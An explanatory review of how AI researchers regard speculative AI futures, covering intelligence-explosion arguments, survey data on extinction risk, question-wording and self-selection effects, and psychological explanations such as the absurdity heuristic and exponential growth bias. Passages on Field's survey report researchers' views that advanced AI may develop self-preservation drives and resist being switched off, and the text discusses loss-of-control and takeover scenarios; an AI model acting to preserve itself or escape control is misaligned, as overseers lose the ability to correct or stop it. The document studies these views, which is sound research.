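# How researchers' attitudes to speculative AI futures shape forecasting and planning

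## What does it mean to dismiss an AI future as science fiction?

Since the 1950s, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have described futures in which machines outthink people, and many of their colleagues have dismissed those descriptions as science fiction. Other critics say that people who take the descriptions seriously have let stories replace their own reasoning. Governments and companies rely on AI researchers when they ask what is coming, so if researchers' attitudes bias their judgment in either direction, that bias could affect forecasts and then plans.

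A speculative account is an argument, scenario or story about a future that goes well beyond what present AI systems do. Dismissal means setting such an account aside because of how it sounds or who holds it, without weighing its argument. Reasoned scepticism means judging it unlikely after weighing the argument and the evidence. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside because they can lead to the same conclusion.

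### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, but researchers agree on little beyond that. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% using cognitive tests designed for people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes the colloquial threshold as a drop-in replacement for most remote workers. Two people who expect the same AI systems in the same year can therefore give different dates for AGI.

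Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at essentially all intellectual tasks. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the physicist Max Tegmark gives the stronger example of a system, or a cluster of systems, smarter than all eight billion people together.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, each round faster than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, a broad term that doesn't require a program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity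 for the next. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work, and even where the gains quickly fizzle out, so a person can believe in recursive self-improvement without believing in an explosion.

Ord's mathematics shows that "explosion" can refer to very different kinds of growth. Suppose an AI system's capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kA^p. Growth is slower than exponential when p is below 1 and exponential when p equals 1. When p is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. But if the growth rate is A log A, capability eventually exceeds every exponential while remaining finite at every date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, since the model will stop fitting at some point before then.

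An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that writers often use "catastrophic risk" to mean the same thing. However, a catastrophe from which humanity recovered would not be existential. A person can believe in superintelligence without believing that it will cause extinction. The philosopher Dan Williams, interviewed by Mounk in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, expects AI to transform the world radically but is not persuaded by arguments that a rogue system will kill everyone. He adds that people should not be "completely dismissive" of those arguments.

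### Forecasts, scenarios, thought experiments and fiction

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to a stated event so that people can score it later. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report a tentative extrapolation that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Scoring it would require deciding beforehand which projects count and how reliably the AI must finish them.

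A scenario is one detailed path that the future could take, not necessarily the most likely one. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes three. In the first, progress stalls while existing tools spread. In the second, AI does most of the development work and people still set the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and that the industry is probably on the second path. These judgments begin to turn the scenarios into a forecast, though they include no numbers that anyone could score.

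A thought experiment imagines one thing changed to see what depends on it. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many human AI researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. They answer that progress would probably slow dramatically, and infer that a vastly larger automated workforce might speed it up. No future event could confirm or refute this thought experiment, so readers can judge it only by whether the inference holds. Adding researchers need not speed up progress as much as removing them would slow it, since the millionth researcher may mostly duplicate what others have done.

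Fiction writers invent people and events without asking readers to believe in them. Finn, who commissions stories about technology, argues in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* (2025) that writing fiction forces people to work out consequences, such as whether a new gadget needs plugging in and what happens when someone drops toast into it. Readers also get to feel what living in the imagined world might be like, but neither benefit makes that world more probable.

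In practice the kinds overlap. An essay from AI and Faith discusses *Europe 2031*, a June 2026 piece about AI-driven unrest that leaves Europe behind. Such works are openly speculative and are not presented as science fiction, but they are plainly meant to influence policy. The essay advises readers to watch for selective accounts of past progress that make a sudden take-off look natural.

### One claim and four reactions

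One current example is the claim that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said in November 2026 that forthcoming models could do this.

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The first step is already beginning. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of newly merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Whether the loop takes off depends on several frictions: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and training runs take months.

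The returns to research effort, r, measure whether growth in research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. When r is above 1, it does, and progress accelerates. Ho and Whitfill estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9, using historical data from three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay progress.

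Lambert gives reasons for doubting this claim. He agrees that models are already improving models, but he expects frictions to slow progress enough that it will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He argues that a researcher gains a lot from three or four coding agents, and some can use thirty or forty, but few people could think up three or four hundred useful tasks a day. He expects AI systems to meet the same limit. He also thinks the research that machines can do alone is too narrow, because an agent can reduce a single error score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together.

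Evidence can strengthen or weaken an argument like that. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest a next step. A judging model that could see how each session had turned out preferred the suggestion of the best model of April 2026 to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For the best model of November 2025, the figure was 51%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This result doesn't refute Lambert's view, but a few more years of such gains would make it hard to defend.

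Someone dismissing the same claim would say that machines that build better machines belong in films, so there is nothing to discuss. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) comes near this in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he calls recursive self-improvement a "trope" and a "rhetorical crutch" for talking about "sci-fi scenarios". Neither phrase bears on whether r exceeds 1. But Newport also gives reasons, including that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough.

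Other people say that a speculative scenario may be true but is not our problem now. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* allows that existential risk deserves some attention but objects to fixating on it while existing AI does harm. This judgment about priorities depends on how much time there is to prepare. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, so governments would have to prepare before it began. If they are right about the speed, governments that wait could be too late to act, though waiting would do little harm if the explosion is slow or decades away.

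The last reaction is silence for fear of ridicule. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. A PhD student told them that anyone who raises these themes in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at one of the companies said that people in academia keep quiet for fear of losing funding. These are impressions of the climate in academia from people who were willing to talk. Most of the people invited did not take part, and those who stay silent are presumably among them. Silence can also come from inattention. Another PhD student supposed that most AI researchers do not think about the problem at all.

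### Why surveys and quotations blur the reactions

Suppose a survey asks for the probability of an intelligence explosion by some date. A sceptic who has considered every obstacle that might slow AI progress and a respondent who laughed at the question may both write 1%. Someone who thinks an explosion is likely but not urgent may give the same high number as someone who is worried, and the difference appears only when they are asked what to fund. Someone who fears ridicule may skip the question or the whole survey. Definitions also vary between studies. Field and colleagues told their interviewees that an explosion means exponential growth that, past a certain point, needs no human intervention. Chan and colleagues require only that AI compress years of advances into months or less, so a respondent could reasonably say no to one and yes to the other.

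Long interviews do better, up to a point. Field and colleagues could separate participants who rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement from a larger group, mostly academics, who accepted the possibility but worried little. They describe the first group as having "dismissed" the premise, but a person can reach that conclusion after a great deal of thought. The sorting also relied largely on one author's reading of the transcripts, with no second reader to measure agreement.

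A single quotation can be hard to classify as dismissal. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings of catastrophe with the remark "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". This could be read as a brush-off or as a fair demand for evidence. Hinton replied that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed.

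*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning behind the investor Marc Andreessen's verdict that arguments for existential risk from AI are unfounded speculation as a chain of premises. Some are explicit, such as the premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The analysts supplied others, including the premise that existential risk arguments are in fact unfalsifiable. The verdict is close to name-calling without the added premises but can be tested as an argument with them, so how a reader classifies it depends on how charitably they read it.

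A single essay can also mix these reactions. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* introduces the takeover scenario as "a persistent trope of science fiction", then argues that self-improvement cannot run away because virtually all real processes reach a steady state. That argument doesn't depend on the remark about science fiction, so it deserves an answer. Ord in effect gives one, which is that growth may well level off, but the plateau could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Within a few paragraphs, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* mocks the idea of a "Hollywood-style war", objects that AI depends on fragile supplies of power and chips, and complains that worst cases obscure nearer dangers.

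A sceptic who gives reasons can still be wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity, and that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will surpass people. He then accuses Pinker of having found further progress implausible at each stage since 2019. Only a comparison of Pinker's dated predictions with the results could settle that claim about his track record.

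### From attitude to forecast to plan

Researchers' attitudes could affect the wider world by shaping what they are willing to discuss, which in turn shapes what they forecast and what institutions prepare for. If a subject is embarrassing, fewer people work on it and test the arguments about it. Forecasters then rely on what respectable people say publicly, and officials don't plan for an event if they see no respectable forecast of it.

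Researchers at the leading AI companies told Field and colleagues that they discuss recursive improvement regularly and that their leaders encourage it, while academics described a culture of scepticism. But this discussion may be a result of belief rather than its cause, since some interviewees said that "deep believers" leave universities for the companies. Sceptical participants added that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Discussion also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. A group that often discusses one idea may only become more confident in a shared mistake, and a forecaster who takes no part in the discussion can still extrapolate a trend.

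Forecasts don't reliably lead to matching plans either. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026) that the company wanted to introduce lawmakers to recursive self-improvement before they started hearing about it in earnest. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, and to draw up emergency plans. A government could do both while thinking an intelligence explosion improbable, as it might insure against a flood. It could also think an explosion likely and do nothing, because it fears that rivals would pull ahead. A government's failure to prepare is therefore weak evidence that it dismisses the forecast. Funders and officials can also influence researchers, who learn not to raise a subject that those groups treat as unserious.

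### Two rival charges

Critics of dismissal argue that it makes forecasters overlook real dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online supplement to a book that warns of extinction, imagines President Roosevelt ignoring Einstein's letter about the atomic bomb because he had first encountered the idea in an H. G. Wells novel. Roosevelt in fact took the letter seriously, so the example illustrates the harm dismissal could do but does not document a case of it.

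Critics of fiction-like framing say it misleads people who take it seriously. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has exploited a long history of stories about intelligent machines, so audiences believe its warnings too readily. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) finds fiction valuable as a warning but cautions that apocalyptic stories could undermine confidence in useful AI. The supplement that invokes Roosevelt partly agrees, conceding that fiction can mislead people who assume it is true as well as people who assume it is false.

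Both charges can be true, and they predict different mistakes. If dismissing speculative accounts blinds forecasters, those who do it should have given probabilities that were too low and dates that were too late. If stories mislead, people immersed in scenarios should have erred in the other direction. They should also tend to rate a detailed story as more probable than the simpler claim it contains.

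## How many AI researchers reject these scenarios?

Only a minority of the AI researchers who answer surveys reject these scenarios outright. Most give catastrophe a small but real probability, although many think AGI is too distant to worry about and very few name extinction as their main concern. The surveys don't measure dismissal directly, because they don't record whether respondents weighed an argument before rejecting it. The figures also depend on who replies and how each question is worded.

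### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed everyone they could find who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. They received 2,778 replies from about 18,500 working addresses (15%). In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described the 2024 results as "coming soon". Researchers were still using the 2023 answers in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared them with the answers of 241 language models.

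The survey presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct. But respondents doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow once machines first outperformed people at all tasks. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in every profession two years after that point, and a 60% chance thirty years after.

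The researchers asked every respondent how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be. They also asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
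| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Because 64% gave both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome a probability above zero, at most 36% can have ruled out the bad one completely, and some of those probably rounded a small number down.

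Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring attitudes when they asked 671 respondents a different question: how far people's concerns about future AI risks result from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Yet 70% of another group they surveyed said society should give AI safety research more priority. If both groups represent the same population, at least a quarter of it holds both views.

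The two views are compatible, because the question about misunderstandings doesn't specify whose concerns. After the 2016 round, Grace (2017) noted that the wording covered both the computer scientist Stuart Russell's technical arguments and journalists' fears of killer robots. Of the 118 people who answered that year, 74 explained what they thought worried people had got wrong. Grace read their most common complaints as a single view, that existing systems work only on narrow, well-specified problems and nobody knows how to make them general. This is reasoned scepticism about how soon AGI will arrive. She suspected that many researchers also think it pointless to worry about a danger decades ahead, and so assume that anyone who worries must expect it soon.

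Russell warns that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In a 2023 survey, 54% of researchers called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

### How the wording changes the answer

AI researchers' forecasts for human-level AI differed by decades depending on how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They fitted a curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

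An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore suggests that respondents answered inconsistently or understood the questions differently. In the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list several possible reasons. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers before the question about all occupations, and these specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. They may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Only the question about tasks asked them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

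The format of the question also affected the answers. When researchers had to name the year for a given probability, their combined answers put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away. When they had to give the probability for a fixed year, the 50% point was 34 years away. A writer can quote 2040 from this survey to show that researchers expect such machines fairly soon, or 2116 to show that they think full automation is remote.

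Wording had less effect on the answers about extinction. The median probability was 10% for extinction through loss of control but 5% for AI causing extinction in any way, even though the first is included in the second and so cannot be more probable. The medians make the difference look larger than it is. People favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a rise from 47% to 51% in the share answering 10% or more was enough to move the median. A difference that small could be chance, although the medians had the same pattern in 2022. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

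A more serious worry is that people say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny number. The reply is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tried the "1 in X" format on AI researchers, so the size of the effect among them is unknown.

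### Do surveys attract the worried?

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an almost identical question about extinction to people attending an event at Harvard University. Their average estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. But the Harvard audience also answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of writing a number, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

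AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting mainly people interested in AI risk by describing its survey as being about "the future of AI progress", with no mention of risk. More than 15,000 of the people it emailed never opened the survey, so most non-respondents could not have been put off by the questions. Of the 3,270 who did open it, 492 left without answering anything, and nearly everyone who began answering reached the end. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group, so people with a strong interest in the subject did not produce the overall result.

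That check doesn't rule out bias from people who didn't reply because they found the subject foolish. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said that he had declined after reading the questions. Suppose researchers who see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. If their true share is p, their share of the replies is 2p/(1 + p), so the observed 38% to 51% would still correspond to a true 23% to 34%. A twofold difference would be larger than any that Grace and colleagues found when they compared the backgrounds of people who did and didn't reply.

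Dietterich also objected that respondents had to assume machines would someday outperform people at everything. This is true of the question everyone received, but the extinction questions did not require that assumption, and more people gave answers of at least 10% to those. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. This is a good reason to distrust the numbers as risk estimates, though they can still show what researchers believe.

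Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. This made little difference to the result, because 59% of the highly cited respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias in the other direction, as expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

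### Field's survey of attitudes and knowledge

Probability estimates reveal little about people's reasons for them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety research. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than most definitions set.

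Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to cluster into two views. In what he calls the "controllable tool" view, future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who preferred to build AGI soon tended to hold the tool view. Field linked beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25, which means many respondents must have mixed the two views.

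Among respondents, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, because AI well short of AGI could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a weapon. Neither figure alone therefore shows how many people reject speculative accounts.

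Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. Some 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. People who knew these terms were more concerned. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

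Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his data cannot establish that. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety than people who find the worry silly, so concern could produce the knowledge. Occupation could also produce both the concern and the knowledge. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, most of them from the fellowship that supported Field's work, and they use the terms at work. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at -0.23 with thinking catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The 15% who trusted the off switch were three or four people.

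Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most barely knew the term for the argument. Field's reasoning would also suggest that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading warnings about technology changes people's beliefs. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings and measured their beliefs before and after. Three of the readings contained warnings: Russell's summary of the control problem, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several dangerous technologies, and a vivid account of near-term AGI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a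 *WIRED* article that did not discuss AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read, and the slight shift towards concern was too small to distinguish from chance.

If people were unconcerned mainly because they lacked information, a good summary of the argument should have changed some minds. However, the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The written comments suggest that some people rejected the arguments because of their substance and others because of their tone. One reader objected to extrapolating from graphs because progress may plateau. Another saw only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

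### What worries researchers most, and whether scaling leads to AGI

In the summer of 2024, researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 people to find out whether the extreme promises and threats that dominate public debate reflect AI researchers' opinions (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They let respondents choose their own worries. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 71% of respondents had PhDs and that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, puts the response rate at 4%.

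The team asked "What worries you most about AI?", and Karanam sorted the answers by hand, as she describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Some respondents rejected the larger fears by comparing them to films. One worried about how people would use "stupid" AI and said they were not worried about a scenario like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. Another complained that people treat AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

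The 3% doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because the questions differ. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure among the eleven scenarios listed. Karanam separately counted people who worried about aligning and controlling AI (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%). Adding them would raise the total to about 10% at most. Her results show that extinction is rarely researchers' main concern, but they cannot show how many think it impossible.

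AAAI (2025) is the report of the association's presidential panel on the future of AI research, in which 24 experienced researchers reviewed the field. According to The Decoder, 475 people answered the accompanying survey, 67% of them academics and 53% from North America. The most quoted result, which van der Weij gives in a forum post on the report, is that 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

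Field's survey produced a similar result, with only 27% agreeing that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. But someone who expects a missing idea to arrive in five years could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time, since methods that count as a departure from scaling in one year may be standard in the next. All these surveys of researchers predate the AI systems of 2026.

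### Signatures and resignations

Researchers have also stated their views publicly outside surveys. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of a real risk that automated AI research will make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing that progress. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

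The list of signatories shows that some people who build these systems take an intelligence explosion seriously, but not what share of researchers do, because nobody counted the people who read the statement and declined to sign. Some of those people may have disagreed with it, while others may have agreed but feared annoying an employer. Signatories also had different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A person could also sign because the statement calls only for the option to slow down, which is useful even if the danger is improbable.

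The surveys may miss some of these people. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who answered the AI Impacts survey as among those who didn't. Still, industry and academic respondents gave the same median estimate for extinction, 5%, and Karanam found no difference in how often the two groups named existential risk. But "industry" covers far more than the few companies whose staff signed, so the average could hide a distinctive view inside those companies.

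Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 prompted several researchers to give personal estimates, which the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collects in a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly affirmed Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

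These figures are far above the survey medians, but people with alarming estimates have more reason to announce them, and journalists more reason to report them. The figures are also estimates of different things. A researcher who expects governments to regulate AI in time could accept Williams's 70% and still think extinction unlikely.

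## What psychological explanations have been offered, and how good are they?

Surveys show what AI researchers believe but little about why, so people on both sides of the dispute have offered psychological explanations. Those who fear advanced AI often attribute their critics' calm to mental habits that make a strange or unwelcome future easy to ignore. The critics attribute the fear to the rewards for raising an alarm and to old intuitions about minds and machines. Most of the experiments behind these explanations used students or the general public, so even if a mental habit is real, it may not explain what AI researchers believe.

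### The feeling that a claim is absurd

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim false because it feels strange. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, describes it as the opposite of the better-known habit of judging something likely because it resembles a typical case. An egg that unscrambles itself and a machine that thinks both feel improbable because they break the usual pattern. In a 2008 chapter on global risks, he added that talk of the end of the world puts people in the frame of mind they use for myths and films.

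Yudkowsky accepts that the heuristic is usually right, but he thinks it fails in three cases. It misleads people when they know an underlying law that should override the surface impression, as with a helium balloon that rises when most objects fall. It also misleads them when they reject good statistics because the conclusion sounds wrong, and when the surface patterns are changing, as he thinks they usually are over fifty years. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for the "absurd" claim that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic.

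Yudkowsky concludes from such cases that, over the last few centuries, people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by dismissing ideas as absurd. He gives examples but no experiment, and one reader objected that absurd-sounding things which later happened are a self-selected sample. A fair test would also count the strange predictions that failed and were forgotten.

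Another reader made a narrower and sounder point. Suppose a dismissive forecaster calls ten claims absurd and gives each a 1% chance, a more cautious forecaster gives each a 10% chance, and one claim comes true. The dismissive forecaster gave that claim a tenth of the probability the cautious forecaster did, and was only slightly more accurate on the other nine, giving each a 99% chance of being false rather than 90%. When each forecaster's probabilities for the ten outcomes are multiplied together, the dismissive forecaster's total is about a quarter of the cautious forecaster's. A claim's strangeness can therefore justify some doubt without justifying near certainty that it is false.

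The heuristic is hard to give up because nobody can investigate every odd claim. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander imagines a man who hears about evolution and refuses to think further because he finds it obvious that monkeys can't turn into humans. Alexander is sure the man has made a mistake but finds it hard to state a rule that would have prevented it. He rejects the suggestion that other people will correct such errors, because it only assumes that those people are less lazy.

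The clearest report of the heuristic being applied to AI is an anonymous comment from a reader of the forum post *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*. The reader had no coherent argument against catastrophe and found the arguments for it convincing, but "the conclusion just sounded silly." A single comment doesn't show how common this experience is among AI researchers.

### Underestimating exponential growth

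Psychologists have much better evidence that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor each period. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an exponentially growing series of numbers and asked them to extend it by intuition. Ninety per cent gave estimates below half the correct value.

Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the error in a formula. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is usually close to 1 and β is about 0.2. For the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, b is 1, and the correct value five years later is 22,026. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would guess 148 × e^(5 × 0.2), or about 400. People who saw a graph instead of numbers did worse, with a β of about 0.04.

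Timmers and Wagenaar then tried inverting the series. A growing population, for example, can be expressed as a shrinking amount of land per person. They gave 35 students in Utrecht 30 seconds for each decreasing series. Among those who had to predict a later value, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter extrapolated about correctly. Wagenaar and Timmers found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) that showing people more of the series doesn't have this effect. So the error depends heavily on the form in which people see the numbers.

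During the pandemic, psychologists studied the bias outside the laboratory. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%, although their guesses for the first three days were too high. In a further study, people who estimated case numbers for the next two weeks in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than people who estimated only the final figure, and were also more willing to support a lockdown.

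Other experiments varied how the growth rate was described. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, 90% of participants underestimated a fast outbreak when they read that cases grew by 26% a day, compared with 67% when they read that cases doubled every three days. Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the people who had to estimate case numbers expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves.

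Several writers have applied this research to AI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites the physicist Albert Bartlett's remark that humanity's greatest weakness is its inability to understand the exponential function, and presents this inability as a reason people fail to grasp how AI could speed up its own development. But the experiments tested quick intuitions, whereas an AI researcher can fit a curve or plot the data on a logarithmic scale. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that people with an advanced education in mathematics also show the bias, but that doesn't establish how often it persists when they have time to calculate.

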